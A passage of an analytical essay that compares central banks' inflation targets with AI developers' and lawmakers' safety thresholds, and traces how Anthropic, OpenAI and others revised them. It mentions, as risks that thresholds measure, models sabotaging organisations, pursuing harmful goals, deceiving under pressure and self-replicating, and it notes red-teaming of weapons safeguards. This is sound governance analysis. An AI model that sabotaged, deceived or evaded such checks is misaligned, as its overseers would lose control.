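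Canada's fixed schedule may help explain the difference. New Zealand's minister and governor had to renegotiate their agreement whenever a governor took office or began a new term, and new governments tended to change it too. Ministers and governors signed 13 agreements between 1990 and 2018. New Zealand has since introduced reviews at least every five years, but changes have still occurred between them. The first review led to new instructions for the Bank in June 2023, and another version replaced them that December.

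### Three ways in which a target can weaken

A central bank can tolerate misses without changing its target, officials can reinterpret the target so that the same number is easier to meet, or the government can change the number. The table gives examples of each from the four countries, including changes that made a target stricter. It is not complete, and it leaves out the steps by which Canada and New Zealand first brought inflation down.

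| Country | Examples of long or large misses | Reinterpretations | Changes to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Mid-1990s, 2008, after the pandemic | Looser: mid-1990s, 1999, 2002, 2018. Stricter: 2012, 2023 | Looser: 1996, 2002 |
| Canada | 2021 to 2023 | Arguably looser: 2021 | None since 1993 |
| Sweden | Early to mid 2010s (too low), after the pandemic | Band dropped in 2010, new kind of band in 2017 | None since 1995 |
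| South Africa | 2007 to 2009, 2022 to 2023, 2026 | Stricter: about 2017, July 2025 | Stricter: November 2025 |

Every country in the table has tolerated misses, sometimes for good reasons. In 2008, oil prices pushed New Zealand's inflation well above 3% just as the global financial crisis began. The Reserve Bank still cut its interest rate by 5.75 percentage points within a year to support the economy, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed inside the target range.

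Reinterpretation is harder to notice, because the number stays the same. Several cases in the table gave the bank something to consider besides inflation. New Zealand's 1999 agreement told the Reserve Bank to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate. Its 2018 agreement added employment as a goal, which the government removed in 2023. Canada's 2021 agreement introduced similar wording about employment. New Zealand's 2018 agreement also dropped the word "average" from the inflation target, which made the Reserve Bank's performance harder to measure strictly, according to MNI's *New RBNZ Agreement Gives Performance Flexibility*.

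New Zealand's early exceptions show how a strict rule can loosen without anyone intending it. From December 1990 the agreements listed shocks that the Reserve Bank could not control and required the Bank to calculate and publish their effect on inflation. The Bank found it increasingly hard to decide which shocks belonged on the list. McDermott and Williams acknowledge that critics could have accused it of manipulating the calculation to meet its target, though few did. Later agreements treated the listed shocks as examples, which left more to the Bank's judgement.

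Formal loosening is the rarest kind of weakening in the table, and both cases are in New Zealand. McDermott and Williams concede that so many revisions could have undermined public faith in the target, but they defend them as a way of writing down what the Bank had learned and what voters wanted. That defence is reasonable for the loosening of the first target, 0% to 2%. This range allows only one percentage point on each side of its midpoint, and Tetlow's simulations of the American economy suggest that even a perfectly steady bank would miss such a range more than a quarter of the time. The defence is less convincing for the 2002 change, because the Bank had found no clear evidence that a higher target would help.

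Both times New Zealand loosened its target, the target was a range with no named point. Since naming 2% in 2012, it has kept that number, even when inflation exceeded 7%. Canada and Sweden have kept their 2% targets for about three decades. Naming a point may have made these targets harder to move, because any change would be obvious. But 2% has also become the usual target in rich countries, so a government that abandoned it would attract attention however it had written its target. AI developers have no common number, so one of them can more easily revise a threshold without standing out.

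## How AI thresholds are written in company frameworks and law

AI developers differ in what they measure as well as in the numbers they choose. Anthropic has a threshold for how fast AI is improving, and xAI has one for how often a model answers forbidden questions. California, New York and the European Union regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them. Thresholds can be numbers or verbal descriptions. Some have tiers with early warnings, and some require a developer to argue that its model is safe. Most documents combine several of these forms, and even those with exact numbers often leave the decision to judgement.

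### Anthropic's descriptions and the numbers inside them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research.

The weapons thresholds are stated in words. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team developing a new weapon. Footnotes add that the team has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates, that the world has perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm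 as COVID-19.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because each new model may add only a little to what the previous one offered. If the date moved forward every year, models could become very dangerous without any one of them crossing the threshold.

The policy sets no test score for "significantly help," so two experts could disagree about the same results. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

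The automated-research threshold looks more exact. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two situations, one of which is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined in the policy as "within a factor of 5". Presumably this means the models may cost up to five times as much as the staff, so they could meet the threshold before replacing people would save any money. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet the test, but models that cost $6 billion would not.

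In the other situation, AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing much of the research. The main test is whether AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these produce a ninefold scale-up. Two such years would produce a scale-up of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so a developer that achieves 81-fold in a single year has doubled its rate of progress. As a formula:

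rate of progress = log(this year's scale-up) ÷ log(normal yearly scale-up)

An 18-fold scale-up might sound like double the normal ninefold, but by this formula it is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

The conditions around this number are much less exact. Anthropic has to estimate the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, a pace nobody can observe. The current pace must be double that estimate, and also double the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

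These judgements already matter because Anthropic is close to the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's private data and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version imply a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. If the normal scale-up is ninefold, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold scale-up, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. It is hard to believe that anyone can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell these apart. In February, Anthropic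 (2026) had already admitted that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. Counting expected acceleration allows the company to act early. Zinner notes that by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so outsiders cannot check its forecast. Their position is much like that of the public in Stein's model, who have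 only the central bank's word for what the bank intends.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to research much stronger security, record and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and report its findings. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of its closest competitors can make a convincing case that their models are safe. It may choose to pause in other situations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decisions. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already create.

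Anthropic also recommends what the whole industry should do at each threshold, though it does not promise to do this alone. The recommendations ask developers to argue their case. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This lets the developer choose the safeguards that work best, but Anthropic recognises that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and it would prefer independent bodies to judge.

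The wording may change again soon. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The current policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research might be sensible, but includes none.

### Tiers and early warnings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

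OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "meaningful" help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

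The self-improvement tiers are the closest to numerical thresholds. A model is High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is to produce new generations of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

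On that scale, Anthropic's doubling would mean a new generation every 10 weeks. A company that took eight weeks per generation would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be well short of OpenAI's Critical tier. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently and start from different baselines, but their thresholds for the same danger are still far apart.

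OpenAI also uses numbers as early warnings. Before testing a model, it decides which scores on its automated tests would indicate that the model may have reached a tier. The framework's main text does not give these scores. The results go to a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper testing. The group bases its advice on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice.

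A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs strong security during development and adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

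OpenAI had to apply the Critical tier in August 2026. A model called Astra performed so well in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It immediately tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, 25 days after announcing these steps, OpenAI said that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*).

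OpenAI acted before it was sure, which in effect gave it a safety margin that the framework does not specify. How much this margin protects depends on how much doubt the company needs before it says it cannot rule something out.

It is less clear whether OpenAI carried out the halt it had promised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, but allowed some training and testing of Astra to continue under the new security rules. This partial halt satisfies the framework only if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, and the framework leaves OpenAI to judge whether it had. The company said it would revise the framework.

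Google DeepMind separates the warning from the threshold more clearly. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, describes "critical capability levels" in words, much as Anthropic and OpenAI describe their thresholds. Google also sets alert thresholds on its tests, and a model that reaches one may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The margin between the two is meant to cover the time until the next tests, so its proper size depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them.

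### Test scores as thresholds

xAI's August 2025 risk management framework sets its limits as plain numbers. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It should also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they don't believe when pressured to.

Anyone who can run the same tests can check whether xAI has kept to these limits. But both limits measure how a model behaves, not how dangerous its abilities are, and neither is very strict. A model that lies in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. If a model answers 5% of forbidden questions and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 wordings of a question has about an even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and getting one answer is not the same as having a weapon, but the calculation shows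 that a precise limit can still be loose.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a number that all developers could use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends comparing models by their perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is calculated as follows:

log-perplexity = −(sum of log(probability the model gave to each correct token)) ÷ number of tokens

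Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities to appear when models score between about 0.68 and 0.7. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

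Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is −90 for both. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first company's model scores 0.90, while the second's scores 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely solve this.

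A more serious difficulty is that models can become more capable while their perplexity stays the same, because developers also improve them after the initial training on text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that, at a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general index of ability rose about half as fast as those of the best such models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

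OpenAI's leaders repeated the call for shared limits on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to exceed it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

### Training compute in law

Lawmakers have also chosen exact numbers, but for the amount of computing used in training. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (simple calculations such as additions or multiplications). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses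 10²⁶, and amendments have brought it close to California's law.

A compute threshold is the closest AI equivalent to a target for published inflation. Before training a model, developers know roughly how much computing it will need, and they can count the operations during training. Outsiders can estimate the total reasonably well from the number of chips and the length of training.

Computing power is only a proxy for danger, which weakens these thresholds. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. California's law would not cover the later model, which would only just exceed the European threshold. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models.

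The EU allows for such errors in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. The threshold is precise, but officials can depart from it when they have better evidence.

Developers can still release a model that crosses a compute threshold, but they take on legal duties. In Europe, they must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they set their own capability thresholds. The law therefore states exactly which companies it covers but leaves them to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for all three laws.

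The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a signatory to define measurable tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory can add other measures, such as estimates of the probability of harm. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak tests, safeguards that may fail, and improvements to the model after testing. The Code is the only document considered here that explicitly requires a margin, but it does not specify the size. The signatory may continue only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It is also unclear whether a phrase such as "significantly help" describes a measurable tier.

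Newer proposals put more emphasis on speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside AI companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- measures to pace the development of the most advanced AI

One of Amodei's suggestions is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A regulator could easily check the length of the wait, but would also need a test of when a model is "much stronger". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation may have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced their own bill for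 AI "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, has no such trigger. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents but have not agreed on a common risk limit, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

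### Limits on harm

The usual reason for limiting capability or computing is that exceeding the limit would make some harm too likely. Several documents specify how severe that harm must be. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that Anthropic used the same figures in a confidential proposal to Congress, which would let the government block a model that threatened harm above either level. OpenAI sets a far higher threshold, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

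These figures specify the size of the harm but not how likely it has to be. A law that blocked every model with any chance, however small, of contributing to 50 deaths would block almost all capable models. A workable limit also needs a probability, or a word such as "material" that leaves the probability to someone's judgement.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They argue for stating the probability mainly because they consider it more principled, since a developer must then say how much risk it is willing to impose before deciding which abilities are too dangerous.

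Suppose, as an invented example, that society decides a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If 20 people a year would attempt such an attack, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. The developer would then look for the level of ability at which a model gives that much help and set its capability threshold there.

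The example also shows why companies rarely do this calculation. If 200 people would make the attempt instead of 20, the improvement allowed for each person falls from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2 million, and nobody knows whether 20 or 200 is closer to the truth. No practical experiment could detect an improvement of even 1 in 200,000, so the developer would have to estimate it from easier tests, such as whether the model helps novices with individual laboratory steps. But a developer that skips the calculation still has to set a threshold, and outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

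Most companies have not stated how much risk they accept. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

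Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks generally failed to quantify how much risk the company would tolerate or to specify the capabilities at which it would pause development. Some of these frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since then. The scores also depend on the standard chosen, and a company could raise its score with numbers that were little more than guesses. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because a developer can name a level of ability at which it would stop without estimating any probabilities.

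The table compares the main documents and the perplexity proposal.

| Document | Quantity measured | Form | Margin | Who judges | What follows a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Help with weapons, potential for sabotage, automation of research | Verbal descriptions, with two numbers for research, plus an argued case | No set size, but expected acceleration counts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards and risk reports, with a promised delay only in some competitive situations |
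| OpenAI, version 2 | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement | Two verbal tiers, with test scores as early warnings | No set size, but OpenAI acted on Astra before it was sure | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from senior staff | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | Dangerous abilities | Verbal levels with alert thresholds | The alert comes before the critical level | Google DeepMind | Alert: a response plan. Critical level: a safety review before release |
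| xAI, August 2025 | Forbidden questions answered, dishonest statements | Numbers: 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 | None stated | xAI | The model does not meet xAI's standard for release |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Number: 10²⁵ operations, open to challenge | None | European Commission, after the developer notifies it | Duties to assess and reduce risk and report incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities, with risk estimates optional | Measurable tiers | Required, but with no set size | The developer, under EU supervision | The developer may continue only if the risk is acceptable |
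| California's SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Numbers: 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | None | The developer, with enforcement by the attorney general | Duties to publish a framework and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute and revenue | Same numbers as California | None | The developer, under state supervision | Similar duties to California's |
| Pachocki's proposal | Perplexity and other measurements | A shared limit that developers have yet to agree | Undecided | Undecided | No further scaling until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone |

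## How AI companies have changed their thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had published eight more by July 2026. This is the best-documented case of an AI company changing its thresholds, because Anthropic keeps the old versions online and publishes a list of changes, usually with reasons.

A revision can do three different things:

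- Clarification explains the policy without moving any model to the other side of a threshold or changing what the company must do.
- Learning changes a threshold or a duty, in either direction, because of new evidence about the danger or the tests.
- Erosion allows something that the old version ruled out, mainly because of cost, convenience or competition.

Loosening a threshold deserves more suspicion if a model was close to the old threshold at the time. It can still be the right decision, because some promises turn out to do more harm than good.

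### Vaguer thresholds in 2024

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels. Its models at the time needed only Level 2. A model would need Level 3 if, for example, it could complete half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could survive and copy itself without human help. Each task would take an expert about two to eight hours. The 50% threshold was precise, but the tasks were placeholders that Anthropic expected to replace.

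In October 2024, version 2 turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically need Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some limit in place while it studied the threats, and now believed these abilities did not require Level 3 safeguards. The change counts as learning, although outsiders had to trust the company's new estimate of the danger.

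Version 2 also replaced preset tests with an argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Critics objected that a company that only has to argue its case can loosen its standards as its models improve.

Although the thresholds had become vaguer, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) now required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

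Another change in version 2 is harder to classify. The first policy required a full round of tests at least every three months, and Anthropic had finished one round three days late. Version 2 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, so the change counts as learning, but it also doubled a limit the company had just missed.

The late round was one of four shortfalls Anthropic disclosed at the time. It had also changed its autonomy tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and run tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold computing buffer the policy required. It judged the risk from all four to be minimal, and revised the policy in response to three.

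### Narrower promises and a precaution in 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, added a higher weapons threshold and split the threshold for automated research in two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. The company said that thresholds do not come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Dropping the earlier promise was a small case of erosion because it removed a deadline that would have arrived two months later, though the new version did describe the next thresholds.

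On 14 May, version 2.2 narrowed the range of threats that the Level 3 security standard covered. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal a model. Anthropic called the change minor and argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, not from the few employees capable of theft.

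Eight days later, the company activated Level 3 safeguards for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that some people had understood the standard to require protection against employees with authorised access, which he considers an unrealistic goal for the time available. Karnofsky later led the rewrite of the policy. His account and the timing suggest that the change was at least partly erosion.

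The activation was a precaution. Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people make biological weapons, but the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Its rules required the safeguards in that situation, even though the threshold did not specify a test score.

### The "zone of ambiguity" and version 3

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. One of the three main reasons it gave was that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they were clearly close to a threshold but nobody could tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time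 they ended.

Anthropic could deal with this doubt by adding safeguards to its own models. But it had also hoped to use the crossing of a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, and "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for that.

The other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness, and that Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher safety levels alone. As an example, it cited the strictest security standard from the think tank RAND, which RAND describes as "currently not possible". However, the policy's next level called only for protection against theft by governments, roughly equivalent to RAND's second-strictest standard. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had described its required safeguards as achievable "with sufficient investment and advance planning".

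The company also argued that a pause by one developer might not make the world safer. Suppose three companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, or 3% in total. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 2%. If the others win its customers and speed up, they might add 1.5 points each, keeping the total at 3%. If they take the pause as a warning and slow down, the total might fall to 1%. The argument depends on how rivals would respond. Anthropic expected the least careful companies to set the pace, but nobody had tested this.

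Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept the Level 3 safeguards but moved protection against theft by governments to the recommendations. It also dropped the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which had implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

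Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic later admitted that it had become hard to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. Two weeks after that, in one of the less noticed changes, it removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research.

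Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it continued to examine that risk, but its policy no longer required it to show that the risk was acceptable. This change and the end of the pause commitment weakened the policy more clearly than any others in its history. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its unilateral commitments, but its announcement did not explain why it had removed this threshold.

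### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had pushed for the changes since February 2025 and is enthusiastic about them. He argues that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. The higher thresholds required security that the company could not have achieved in time without pausing, possibly for years, or severely restricting the use of its models. Its leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach those thresholds within two years.

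Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky saw little benefit to the public if rivals carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not believe that this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

A simple formula shows how this pressure works. Suppose that declaring a crossing costs a company C, and that failing to declare a real one costs it S in lawsuits, lost trust or actual harm. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, a company that considers only these costs will declare when:

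p > C ÷ S

If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold costs a company $10 billion, and wrongly failing to declare it costs $20 billion, the company will wait until it is more than 50% sure. If declaring costs $1 billion instead, it will wait only until it is more than 5% sure. Stricter consequences for crossing a threshold can therefore delay warnings.

Version 3 reduced C. A government could instead raise S by penalising companies that conceal that a model has crossed a threshold, or let an independent body decide whether it has. Karnofsky's argument shows that burdensome triggers work badly when companies assess themselves, but that is not by itself a reason to give up the triggers.

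Karnofsky also argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner will finish faster by trying to beat a personal record than the world record. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because the work required many teams to cooperate on a goal they could reach. The higher security goals seemed so distant that they created little urgency. His argument resembles Dovis and Kirpalani's advice to set the strictest rule that even an opportunistic policymaker would keep.

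The Roadmap's early results give this view some support. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them through its bug bounty programme. The deadline was January 2027, and the company reported that it had met the goal in October 2026. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and this research goal required a far smaller sacrifice than a pause would.

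### The case against version 3

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic should not have kept a promise that no longer made sense, and thanks the company for saying so before it broke the promise. But he complains that people had relied on the promise. Some had decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it partly because of its safety commitments, and the company's staff had used the policy to answer critics.

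One critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Hubinger has since argued that he was only describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, and every version of the policy allowed for revisions. But he had also cited a commitment to define, by the time the company reached Level 3, the conditions for stopping after that level. This appears to be the promise that version 2.1 dropped in March 2025, two months before it was due. So critics have some basis for suspecting that Anthropic retreated in small steps before the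 large one.

In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3, concedes that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He also says that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3 in January 2025. Karnofsky saw the policy differently from the beginning. He helped develop the idea with METR in 2023, and METR's original proposal included an exception for companies whose rivals raced ahead.

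Karnofsky dislikes the assumption that any loosening is dishonourable, because it makes companies afraid to correct mistakes. But outsiders cannot see a company's private reasons. If a company can drop any promise it now considers mistaken, its promises give outsiders no assurance beyond their trust in its judgement. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic should now call its plans intentions rather than commitments.

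GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund first reacted negatively to version 3 but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy the retreat without copying the new reports. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used its escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

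Williams and Freund still considered the new safeguards too dependent on Anthropic's own reports. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither measure would have depended on what rivals did, so competition does not explain why Anthropic left them out.

They also argued that companies that blame a lack of regulation should campaign harder for it. Amodei has since proposed principles for AI legislation, but he did so nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment.

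### Rewording the research threshold

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy set its research threshold at AI that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress, so productivity could double much earlier than the pace of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace of progress. This mainly clarified the threshold, although the company settled on the reading that is harder to meet.

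In July Anthropic dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without help from AI, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. The threshold was meant to detect AI improvement that feeds on itself, and a steady trend might simply continue.

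The change looks like learning because the reason for it concerns the danger. The timing is less reassuring, since the new wording took effect on 8 July, only a week before the date of the models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold. However, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

According to Zinner, Anthropic declared in November that it had crossed the threshold, after warning investors that it "may imminently meet" it. If the company had wanted the new wording to help it avoid declaring a crossing, it did not use it that way for long. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that the news brought criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

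Karnofsky's argument would predict this, because a declaration no longer obliged the company to pause. But Anthropic made the announcement in a document for investors, and companies can be sued for leaving important facts out of such documents. In the formula, C had fallen and S had probably risen, so we cannot tell from this episode which change mattered more.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. Version 2, from April 2025, kept only the high and critical tiers. The change was little more than a clarification, because the lower tiers had not prevented any release.

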